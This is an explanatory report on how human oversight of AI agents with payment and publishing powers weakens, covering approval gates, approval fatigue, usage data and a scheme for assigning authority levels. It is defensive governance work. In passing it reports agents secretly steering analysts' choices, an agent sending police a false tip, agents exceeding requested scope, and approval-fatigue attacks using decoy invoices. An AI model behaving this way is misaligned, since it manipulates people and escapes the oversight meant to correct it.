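# How human oversight loosens when AI agents spend money and speak in public, and how to restore it

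## How AI agents pay and publish, and what human control used to consist of

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. A person gives it a goal, such as paying the bills due this week, and the program works out the steps and carries them out using tools, which are software connections to a mailbox, a bank account, an online shop or a company's social media page. Definitions vary, but they generally share the features listed in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). An agent plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

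Businesses can now buy AI agents that pay suppliers, book travel, answer customers and reply to public reviews. Human oversight of such an agent means that someone can find out what it is about to do or has done, and can prevent or correct it. Banks, accountants and editors developed most of the controls for this before AI existed. They designed them for human staff, who work at human speed, can be identified by name and can lose their jobs.

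How much an agent can do unsupervised depends on two settings that IMDA treats separately. The agent's *action-space* is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Its *autonomy* is its freedom to choose its own steps and take them without asking. An agent that can reach the company's bank account but must ask before every payment has a wide action-space and little autonomy. The operator, the person or organisation that sets the agent running and gives it its powers, can change each setting independently.

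### Agents with financial authority

An agent has financial authority when it holds a credential that lets it start a payment: a card number, the key to a digital wallet, or an API token (a password that one program presents to another). *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, defines a narrower class, the "autonomous financial agent". Such an agent has continuing access to money or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions by itself, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as payment networks and other agents. The approval condition excludes what the survey calls co-pilots, which wait for a person to confirm. The narrower class suits research on attacks, but the wider one is more useful for overseeing agents, because an operator can turn a co-pilot into an autonomous agent by changing which of a payment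 company's functions it calls.

Two older kinds of software fall outside both definitions. An advisory chatbot can recommend a payment but cannot make one, so its mistakes do no harm until a person acts on them. A fixed-rule trading program moves money, often in large amounts and without anyone approving each trade, but its owner wrote the rule and can read it beforehand. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) writes that earlier systems automated a narrow rule or a single prediction, while agents increasingly handle the whole sequence from gathering information to executing a decision. Some of that information is text written by strangers, such as an invoice or a complaint, and the operator cannot check in advance what the agent will do with it.

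### Paying a supplier's invoice

A small company might use an agent to handle its bills and online reviews. An invoice for $4,000 arrives by email. The company has given the agent access to its mailbox, so the agent reads the invoice, compares it with the purchase order, and then goes to the company's account at Mercury, a US business banking platform that other programs can operate.

According to Mercury's developer guide *Send Money*, the agent needs a token with permission to write as well as read. This token also lets the agent create or change a recipient, which is the saved record of a supplier's bank details. A person could usefully check these changes, since swapping bank details is a standard form of invoice fraud. The company can also invite the supplier to enter its own details, so that the agent doesn't have to.

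The agent can then send the money in two ways. If it calls the direct function, the payment leaves immediately by bank transfer, cheque, domestic wire or real-time payment, and Mercury does not apply the company's approval rules. The control on this route is a list of internet addresses from which the company has agreed to accept instructions, which identifies the machine that sent the order but does not verify that the invoice is genuine or the amount right. If the agent calls the queueing function instead, Mercury holds the payment until an authorised person other than the token's creator releases it in the dashboard. International wires always go through the queue.

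So whether there is an approval gate, a point at which an action waits until a person approves or rejects it, depends on how somebody set up the software. An operator can enforce the gate by issuing a token that works only for the queueing function or by leaving the address list empty. With a full token and a listed address, the gate is there only as long as the agent's software keeps using it.

Once the payment goes out, control passes to the payment rail, which is the card network, bank transfer system or other channel that carries the money. By default, Mercury refuses a direct payment with the same recipient, account, amount and method as another within 24 hours, which catches an agent stuck in a loop. Otherwise, a person can only watch the status change from pending to sent, and try to get the money back if it should not have been sent.

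### Answering a public complaint

The same agent finds a one-star Google review complaining that a delivery arrived broken and nobody answered the phone. It drafts a reply. To post it, the agent needs authorisation from the business's Google account, with a permission that covers managing the business as well as replying to reviews. It then makes a single call, documented in Google's *Method*, that creates a reply if there is none and overwrites any existing one, so the agent can also rewrite replies the business posted earlier. The only other condition is that Google has verified the business location.

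According to Google's *Manage customer reviews*, Google then checks the reply against its content policies, usually within ten minutes, though the check can take up to 30 days. The reply appears under the review in the business's name, with no employee named, and Google notifies the customer. The business can edit or delete the reply afterwards.

Google checks the reply only against its own rules. The business has to notice whether the reply admits fault, promises a refund that the company won't pay, or gets the facts wrong, and it can dependably do so only before the call. Deleting the reply later doesn't recall the notification. Mercury can hold the money for an invoice, so the gate on a payment can be outside the agent's software, whereas the gate on a review reply has to be in the operator's own software or in a product that the operator buys.

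Such products exist, and they make human approval optional. *Introducing the Review Response Agent* (2025), an announcement from Birdeye, which manages reviews for businesses, describes an agent that routes some replies to a person, such as replies to negative reviews, and publishes others directly "when safe". Growably (2026), which sells similar software, added replies to Facebook reviews in May, either as suggestions that a person edits and sends or as automatic answers under rules set beforehand. These vendors' own descriptions show that businesses can buy unattended public posting, but not how many customers turn it on. Meta (2026) offers businesses an agent for WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, but it answers in private chats, where a bad reply reaches one customer rather than everyone comparing shops.

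### The controls built for human payers

Payers must first prove who they are. UK and EU rules require strong customer authentication. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, explains this as two or more independent elements out of knowledge (a PIN), possession (a phone) and inherence (a fingerprint). An agent has no fingerprint and is not supposed to have the PIN. One workaround is a token, limited in time and scope, which attests that the user passed authentication earlier. This moves the human step from the moment of payment to the moment of delegation, so the payer loses the pause in which they might notice that the amount looks odd. A more elaborate approach is a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy and on what conditions.

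The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) repeats a commitment to start revoking the authentication rules so that the Financial Conduct Authority can write more outcomes-based ones. An earlier review found that the existing rules reduced fraud but created burdensome friction for customers.

Companies add approval by a second person so that a wrong payment goes through only if two people are dishonest or careless. But a rule that requires two approvals may put the payment in front of only one other person, because under the rules in Mercury's *Navigating approvals*, an employee who submits a payment and is also an approver counts towards the required number. A stricter setting, described in Mercury's *Enabling dual admin approvals*, sends payments above a daily limit to a second administrator, and sends any request to change or switch off that limit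 to the other administrators too.

Payment companies disagree about who may approve an AI agent's requests. On Mercury's queue, the approver must be someone other than the creator of the agent's token, so a founder who works alone cannot approve what her own agent proposes. Under Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a key that the business has tagged as belonging to an agent counts as an independent actor, so an account's sole administrator may approve its requests. Stripe's rule is far more practical for a one-person firm, but it means that "two-party approval" can consist of one human and one piece of software, and a single lapse of attention can let a bad request through. Stripe does take a cautious approach by default, requiring approval before an agent's key can make refunds, payouts, outbound payments and several other transactions or changes. A request that nobody approves within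 14 days expires.

Spending limits cap the damage when approval fails or nobody asks for it. Mercury, for instance, lets a company set a daily maximum for each user. Pending payments count towards the maximum, and anything above it needs review. A spending limit on an agent works the same way, provided that something outside the agent enforces it.

After the money is spent, a bookkeeper reconciles the bank statement with invoices and receipts to find duplicate payments, unknown payees and bills for goods that never came. This works because the person who spent the money did not write all the records. Refunds and disputes are the last resort, and they depend heavily on the payment rail and on who was at fault. Freshfields note that when a fraudster tricks a UK consumer into sending a bank transfer, the sending payment company must in most cases reimburse the consumer, up to £85,000, and split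 the cost equally with the receiving company. Regulators have not said whether anything similar will apply when an agent sends the money.

### The controls built for human publishers

The controls on publishing are mostly habits and house rules, with no intermediary like the bank that handles a payment. Someone drafts the text, and an editor reads it and can refuse to publish it. In a company, a communications manager and sometimes a lawyer do this instead. The text is published under the name of a person or organization that readers can hold to account, and the publisher issues a correction if it proves wrong.

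Drafting provides some control, because an employee who answers ten complaints by hand has to read them. Sign-off has the same weakness that the review reply exposed, because the posting system checks whether the account has permission but cannot check whether an editor has seen the text. The named publisher remains, but as a weaker control. The reply on Google carries the name of the business, so the customer knows whom to blame, but not whether a manager, a trainee or a program wrote it. A correction reaches fewer people than the original unless the publisher makes an effort, and it depends on someone still reading what went out.

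### Where the person stands

Whether an agent is paying or publishing, a person can oversee it in one of three ways: by approving each action before it happens, by watching the agent and interrupting it when necessary, or by reviewing the record afterwards. The quickest way to tell which one a company uses in practice is to ask what happens when that person is away.

If an approver is at lunch, the invoice waits, whereas an agent that is only being watched pays it anyway. Watching therefore works only when an action is visible while it is under way and slow enough to interrupt. A real-time payment leaves almost no time to step in, and a reply going through Google's policy check leaves perhaps ten minutes. A reviewer comes in too late to prevent the first mistake but can repair it and stop the next one, so the usefulness of review depends on how accurate the records are and how reversible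 the actions are.

Real deployments mix the three. A company might review purchases under $200 at the end of the month and approve everything larger beforehand. IMDA describe four degrees of human involvement. At the highest, a person approves every action. At the next, the agent needs approval before making a payment, and the person can take over or pause it at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. At the lowest, the person approves nothing but may audit later. Mao and colleagues grade financial agents on a similar scale, where humans approve exceptions, review periodically, or only set goals and constraints. IMDA consider continuous oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and people who must approve a stream of harmless requests stop examining them, a decline known as approval fatigue.

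### Company cards for agents

Mercury's agent cards are an example of how vendors now combine these pieces. Bacudo (2026), in *Mercury launches Spend with employee & agent cards*, dates the product to 12 August 2026. According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, a person creates a virtual card in the app and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent can then fetch the card number, expiry date and security code and enter them at a checkout with nobody present. It cannot raise the limit, unfreeze the card or create another agent card, and the customer cannot switch these restrictions off. It may be able to create ordinary virtual cards, but it cannot read their numbers. Once the agent has fetched its own card's details, they are held wherever the agent runs, including with the supplier of the AI model, and the customer is responsible for keeping them safe. The customer is also responsible for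 the agent's spending, which Mercury compares to an employee's purchases on a corporate card.

Ramp, a US company that sells spending software to businesses, limits an agent's permission to a single purchase. Under Ramp's *Agent Cards*, the agent obtains a new card number for one merchant, up to the amount it requested, and the number expires after its first authorisation or after 12 hours. The money comes from a fund capped by the company, and Ramp blocks certain kinds of merchant, including casinos, securities brokers and pharmacies. In the version on sale, the agent acts with the identity and permissions of the employee who connected it, and the log shows both agent and employee ("Claude, on behalf of Dana"). The Paypers' *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI driven payments* reports a third such product, also a virtual card with controls.

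With all of these cards, the company can decide what to allow when it sets the limits, before the purchase, and check the purchase afterwards. Ramp's card does not yet support 3-D Secure, the step in which a card issuer asks the cardholder to confirm an online purchase. Ramp warns that this affects transactions in places including the UK, the European Economic Area, India, Japan and Australia, so authentication designed for a human payer still stops the agent there. Reconciliation is a weaker check on the agent, because the agent that makes the purchase also attaches the receipt, writes the memo and assigns the accounting code after checkout. The bookkeeper who reviews the purchase gets the merchant and the amount from the card network, but relies on the agent to explain what the purchase was for.

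Finance chiefs seem warier of autonomous AI than the range of products suggests. PYMNTS, a payments trade publication, found that 52% of them would use it to recommend changes to liquidity or payment timing, while fewer than one in three would let it reallocate budgets.

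## Which human controls weaken first

Human controls over an agent don't all weaken at the same speed. As people get used to working with one, they seem to lose control, or give it up, in roughly this order:

1. Approval of each action. The operator lets the agent do some things, and later most things, without asking.
2. Attention to the approvals that remain. People still click, but they read less.
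3. Narrowness of standing permissions. A standing permission is consent given once that lets the agent repeat a kind of action without asking again. Over time, the permitted kind of action gets broader.
4. Timely knowledge of what the agent did.
5. Reversal, which means undoing an action's effect, for example by a refund or a deletion.
6. Revocation, which means withdrawing the agent's credentials so that it can no longer act.

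This order is inferred from separate pieces of evidence. No study has followed a group of operators through all six losses, and most measurements come from programmers using a single product. The evidence is fairly good for approval and attention but weak for reversal and revocation.

### Approval of each action

The most detailed data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the researchers could follow whole sessions. In the public API, through which other companies build on Anthropic's Claude models, they saw a wider range of uses but only isolated tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as sending one email). They sampled 998,481 of these calls. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data themselves, so they had Claude classify them.

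At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. All these users had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out must have averaged about five a day. The study is therefore partly comparing occasional users with very heavy ones, who may have wanted fewer prompts from the start.

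The API data suggest that approval also becomes less common as tasks get harder. A person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's two explanations are that approving every step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. If the pattern holds in finance, an agent that closes a month's accounts will get less supervision per step than one that pays a single bill.

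By the summer, many users had stopped approving each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

Until then, the prompts continued unless a user acted to stop them. On 14 August Anthropic reversed this for new sessions on its individual and team plans, which now start in "auto mode" unless someone has chosen otherwise. In auto mode, a separate AI model allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. When it blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for approval. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would get the same default the following week, which extends the change beyond programmers. Claude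 Code's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, with no restriction by plan in recent versions.

Administrators can still set manual approval as the default for their organisation, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But a supplier can now end routine approval for most of its customers with a software update, so an operator who wants manual approval should set it explicitly rather than rely on the default.

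### Attention to the approvals that remain

Approval fatigue may already show in how often users approve requests. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and the August announcement reported 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. More suspiciously, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of the permission requests. This gap probably overstates the problem, though, because users can reject a plan over taste, while a routine command gives them little to disagree with.

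Better evidence comes from tests with a known right answer. In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or a deadline, though an operator could easily mistake it for growing trust in the agent.

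People also approve requests without scrutiny in software that doesn't involve AI. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older research showing that few users read or understood permission screens when they installed software, and that people accepted consent dialogs because they looked like familiar boilerplate. With agents, the request may also lack the information needed to judge the action. A $900 payment can look fine to an approver who doesn't know that the agent has already paid for the same job twice.

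Long use may also weaken the overseer's judgment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an automated system makes people worse at overseeing it. The paper builds on what Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its human operator has when it needs help. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research, much of it about automation other than AI agents, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular rate of decline.

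When a reviewer's attention is limited, asking for approval more often can weaken oversight. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests and reads each one with a reviewer who is on the three-hundredth and approves a malicious action without reading it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause this approval fatigue. For example, an attacker could submit forty small, genuine-looking invoices to a payments queue before the fraudulent one.

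Reviewers may well stop paying attention, and so stop catching errors, before anyone removes the approval step. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, while the rate of full auto-approval took hundreds of sessions to double. Inattention and irritation also lead people to remove the step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that auto-approval contributed to 80 of them, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Approval of each action still belongs at the top of the list because many people drop it almost at once, as the 20% figure for new users shows.

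### Narrowness of standing permissions

People who are tired of prompts can usually click "don't ask again", which turns one approval into a standing permission. Among Claude Code users, 62% had either done this for shell commands or used the mode that skips checks. Shell commands are typed instructions to the computer, and they can do nearly anything the user could. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

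Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Judging by the totals, these are probably shares of all active users. If so, almost everyone who wrote a standing rule wrote at least one broad one. A Python program can delete files, send data to a stranger or call a bank, so a rule that permits Python is broad even though it names only one tool.

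Payment permissions can also be broader than they look. An agent that is only allowed to pay saved suppliers can pay anyone if it can also edit the suppliers' bank details, as a Mercury token with write permission allows. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes the extreme case, an agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments, which companies have for decades assigned to different people.

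An agent with narrow permissions can also do too much. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their assigned workspace but did more than anyone had asked. When a user refuses an agent's request, the agent is designed to look for another way to finish the task.

One experiment suggests that attention is the weaker of the two controls. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who wrote standing rules for an agent, including rules that told it to ask first, blocked less overreach than those who decided everything case by case. But of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically. Participants approved the other 133 at prompts that their own rules had triggered.

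### Knowledge, reversal and revocation

Programmers mostly still know what their agent is doing. Claude Code's median stretch of uninterrupted work was about 45 seconds. Only the longest stretches grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A company that reviews its agent's small purchases at the end of the month is in a far worse position, since it may learn about a mistake four weeks late. It may also struggle to understand what it finds. In a survey of more than 1,500 senior finance leaders for Avalara, a tax software company, 76% said they had no dedicated in-house expertise to understand how their agents work (Arora, 2026, *How the race to deploy AI agents is outrunning finance governance*).

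People lose the ability to reverse an action after they lose knowledge of it, because they can't undo what they haven't noticed, and the deadlines for disputing a charge or recalling a transfer keep running in the meantime. Reversal's place in the order is the least certain, though, because people lose attention gradually, while the chance of reversing a payment depends mainly on the payment rail. If the agent makes a payment that can't be recalled, people lose the ability to reverse it at the same moment they lose approval. The list above therefore fits recoverable actions best. In Anthropic's study, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample, and its example was sending an email to a customer.

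Revocation probably lasts longest. One person can freeze a card or cancel a token without understanding what the agent has done, and giving up that power saves nobody any time. Even in the Claude Code mode that bypasses permission checks, explicit rules forbidding an action still apply, and the user can change modes at any time. But a company can formally have this power and still be unable to use it quickly. In the Avalara survey, 46% said their plans for responding to an AI incident were untested or unfinished.

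### Whether experienced users supervise less or differently

Anthropic interprets its February figures more optimistically. Experienced users, who approved less, interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.) Anthropic thinks users change strategy as they gain experience, letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

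People who reject 39% of plans are still exercising judgement. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. This comparison doesn't support the idea that manual approval was preventing much harm, but it comes from the announcement of auto mode, a model did the grading, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

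The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence, because turning off approval prompts accounts for part of it. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad one by rejecting the request, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once the prompts are off, interrupting is the main way left to object, so the rate could rise even if the person objected less often overall. Settling this would require adding rejections and interruptions together at each level of experience. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

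The reasons users interrupt Claude matter more than how often they do it. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Less often, users had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but users can interrupt for nearly all of these reasons without checking whether any action is dangerous. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps run without intervening.

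Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. This helps, but it depends on the agent recognising when it is unsure, so an operator can't count it as human control.

A later experiment raises doubts about how independently experts steer agents. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes the study, which three Anthropic researchers published in October 2026. Fifty analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advisory programme for farms, and each made four choices between two reasonable methods. The researchers had secretly instructed the agent to favour a randomly chosen method in each pair. The analysts picked the favoured method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without influence. When analysts had already stated a preference, they switched in 60% of cases if the agent argued for the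 alternative and in 6% if it agreed with them. Afterwards, 52% of those who answered a questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

Both methods were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the study covered a single task and that the researchers had deliberately set the agents to take sides. Still, the analysts were specialists actively directing an agent, the kind of supervision Anthropic's February study describes, and many of them couldn't tell how much the agent was influencing them.

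So experienced programmers probably do supervise differently. But nobody has shown that their watching catches the harmful actions that approval was supposed to catch.

### What does not carry over from coding

Anthropic warns that its strongest findings may not generalise. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls on its public API, while finance, e-commerce and customer service each accounted for a few percent at most. Programmers can also run code before releasing it to see whether it works, but there is no equivalent test for an invoice. To find out whether the goods arrived and the price is right, somebody has to check the delivery note and the contract, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save. Anthropic expects that this could slow the growth of trust in fields such as finance. It could also leave people with fewer other ways to catch mistakes once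 they stop checking.

Interrupting works for programmers because they are often watching the agent. Nobody is watching an agent that pays bills overnight, and an instant transfer or an email leaves no time to step in. People who use these agents might therefore give fewer approvals without the increase in interruptions seen among programmers.

Programmers also tend to suffer from their own mistakes, whereas an employee who approves an agent's payments risks the company's money. The employee may check less carefully because they have less to lose personally, or more carefully because they may have to answer to an auditor.

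A few uses in the API data come closer to payments and messages. Anthropic had Claude rate tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Agents making cryptocurrency trades averaged 7.7 for autonomy, among the highest scores listed, and 2.2 for risk. Agents that automatically sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Some people are evidently willing to let agents trade and write to others unsupervised, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

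Outgoing messages can cause trouble that a programmer rarely meets, because a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file but can't take back a message someone has read. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes two incidents that Anthropic had already disclosed. During an internal test, Claude sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the company's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website.

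Approval fatigue is the finding most likely to carry over from coding agents, because researchers saw it in permission screens and consent dialogs long before those agents existed. A clerk approving 200 similar invoices is in much the same position as a programmer approving 200 similar commands. We don't know how quickly the clerk's attention declines.

### Where finance chiefs still hold back

Most large companies have barely begun to loosen oversight of agents with financial authority. PYMNTS Intelligence's *How Agentic AI Went From Zero to CFO Test Runs* (2025) surveyed 60 chief financial officers (CFOs) of US firms with revenues of at least $1 billion. PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications* reports that nearly 7% had agents in live finance work and that none would give an agent both full access to company data and permission to execute transactions.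 Only five of the 60 CFOs (8.3%) would accept even moderate autonomy.

A survey of 60 senior technology executives in May found the same divide between letting agents retrieve information and letting them act on it. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* reports that every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. Only retailers let agents execute anything, and just 5% of them did so, with human approval. In a sample this small, that may have been a single company.

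Finance chiefs are holding back from agents even though most expect them to be useful. In a PYMNTS Intelligence survey, about 43% expected a high impact from agents that reallocate budgets, and another 47% expected a moderate one. Yet fewer than one in three would let an agent do it, according to the PYMNTS figures on autonomous AI cited earlier. They seem to lack confidence in unchecked output. Maximor's *CFOs Set New Bar for Finance AI* (2026) reports a survey of 100 CFOs at mid-sized US companies, of whom 14% completely trusted AI to produce accurate accounting data on its own and 97% called human oversight critical. Maximor has a commercial interest in these answers because it sells software marketed as asking for human input at the right moments.

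In a Visa survey reported by CFOtech US, 60% of Americans said they would not let AI spend any amount without approval.

These are all statements of intention, and finance departments are under pressure to move fast. In the Avalara survey, whose respondents all worked at organisations that had at least evaluated agents, 92% felt personal career pressure to show that their investments in agents were paying off. For 71%, that pressure was entirely or mostly about how fast they deployed agents, while 7% said that governance came first. About 30% had not updated their internal controls in the past year to account for what AI does.

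Garner Health, a US healthcare company, has automated much of its finance work without letting an agent handle payments. In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Garner's CFO, Jake Shuster, says that Claude generates most of the company's finance work, from bank reconciliations to the monthly close, for an accounting team of four. Anthropic's August announcement lists Garner among the companies that made auto mode the default for all their employees. Shuster insists that his accountants must still know what good work looks like. But bank reconciliation is one of the checks that would expose an agent's bad payment, so a company that automates it first weakens its timely knowledge before it gives up any payment approvals. The coding data suggest the opposite order.

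### Signs that control is loosening

An operator can watch for these losses with five measurements. No study has established safe values for them, so it is useful to compare them with the operator's own figures from a few months earlier.

The approval rate is the easiest measure to collect, but also the easiest to misread, because it is only meaningful when compared with the share of requests that deserved refusal. The operator can estimate that share by having someone carefully recheck a random sample. Suppose the recheck suggests that 2% of requests were bad, and the approver accepted 99.5%. Out of 1,000 requests, about 20 should have been refused. The approver refused only 5, so at least 15 of the 20 bad requests were approved.

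Decision time should be measured from when the approver opens the request, since a request can wait in a queue for hours. Most people need more than half a minute to read a 150-word reply to a customer, so if the typical approval takes five seconds, most replies aren't being read in full. For payments, it helps to compare decision times for large and small amounts, because an approver who spends as long on $40 as on $9,000 has probably stopped looking at the amount.

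The share of money that moves under standing permission shows how far human approval of spending has loosened, which a count of payments can hide. A company might pay 400 invoices a month worth $500,000, with 380 small ones, worth $100,000 in total, going out automatically. If someone then raises the threshold so that 390 go out automatically, worth $250,000, the share of payments that nobody approves rises only from 95% to 97.5%, but the share of money rises from 20% to 50%. For public communication, the nearest equivalent is the share of posts that nobody read before they went out.

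Time to discovery is the time between an agent's mistake and a person learning of it. The operator should compare it with the time available to reverse that kind of action. If errors take 20 days to surface and the supplier accepts refund requests for only 14, the company learns of them too late to request a refund. This measure leaves out mistakes that nobody finds, so it will understate the problem unless someone also rechecks a sample of old transactions.

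An operator can test an approver's attention directly by putting a few false requests into the queue, such as an invoice with altered bank details or a draft reply that promises a refund against company policy, and counting how many the approver refuses. The operator must set up the system so that approving a false request doesn't send money or publish anything. Some of the false requests should come late in a long batch, when the approver is most likely to be tired. Small tests give only rough estimates. If an approver catches 16 out of 20, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. A fall from 16 to 14 the next quarter may be chance, but a fall to 5 almost certainly isn't.

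## Sorting payments and messages by the approval they need

People who have to approve everything an agent does soon stop reading the requests, so the operator must choose which actions an approver should review. The operator lists what the agent can do and sets a level of authority for each action, rather than one level of trust for everything.

### Four levels of authority

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes four levels:

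- Assist: the agent gathers material, and a person decides what to do with it.
- Recommend: the agent proposes a specific action, and a person carries it out.
- Act with approval: the agent carries out the action after a person agrees to it.
- Act alone (Han's term is "act autonomously"): the agent carries out the action without asking.

In lending, the same agent could retrieve an applicant's credit data, recommend loan terms, issue those terms once a person approves them, or decide by itself whether to approve a loan and how to price it.

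Many such scales exist. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its five levels after the user's role, from operator down to observer. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds a top level at which an agent may also hand some of its authority to other agents. A small operator doesn't need the extra level if it lists "give a task to another agent" as a separate action.

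The last of these papers, like IMDA, separates what an agent may do from how independently it may act. For each action, an operator therefore decides whether the agent may take part in it at all and, if so, whether it must ask first. The same agent might be allowed to order paper without approval but barred from writing to journalists.

Han argues that an operator should delegate only as much authority as it can later account for. In an experiment with credit data, a model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold, so an auditor who had only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal. When a person approved an action, the firm can at least ask that person why. An agent that acts alone should therefore record, as it acts, its instructions, the information it uses and the software version it runs.

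### Listing the actions

An operator can work through the list in six steps.

1. Start from the agent's tools and credentials, because its job description may leave things out. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, warns that "capability is not authority": an agent may be able to do things that its operator never meant to allow. A Mercury token for paying suppliers can also change their bank details, so both actions belong on the list.
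2. Split any tool that can do several different things. "Send a message" covers both confirming a delivery date and admitting legal liability. Each entry should name the effect and the recipient.
3. Judge each action by the six criteria below, and give it a level.
4. Split an entry again if its level depends on a condition. "Reorder paper" might become "reorder paper from the usual supplier for under $100" and "place any other order".
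5. Look for powers that seem reasonable alone but are harmful together, such as changing a supplier's bank details and paying invoices.
6. Send a person everything that isn't on the list, and any listed action that looks unusual. Gong would escalate an unusual payment amount or a change in the agent's wallet permissions. IMDA's framework likewise counts behaviour outside the agent's normal pattern as a reason to require approval.

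The operator then has to enforce the levels outside the agent. If the agent may only recommend a payment, it shouldn't hold a credential that lets it pay. The list also goes out of date. Han would renew an agent's authorisation whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially.

### Six criteria

Amount is the easiest criterion to apply, but operators can underestimate it. The relevant amount is the most the agent could spend before anyone checks. For example, an agent that repeats a $40 order every day until a monthly review will have spent about $1,200.

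How reversible an action is depends on whether the operator can undo its effect, at what cost and by what date. A firm can usually return unopened packs of paper, but it may never recover money sent to the wrong account.

A counterparty is new if the operator has not dealt with that person or business before using the same details. A supplier the operator has used for ten years should count as new if its bank details changed this morning.

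Audience means the people who will read a message and anyone they might pass it on to. For example, a reply to one customer can reach other people if the customer posts a screenshot.

Disclosure means telling someone a private fact, such as a home address, an employee's illness or what another customer paid.

A commitment binds the operator to something later, even when it costs nothing today. Examples include a free trial that turns into a subscription, a promise to deliver by Friday, and a discount that the buyer will expect again next year.

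One serious concern should be enough to require approval. Adding or averaging scores lets five harmless answers outweigh a bad one. An email that costs nothing, goes to a single known customer and commits the firm to nothing would score very well, even if it contained another customer's medical details.

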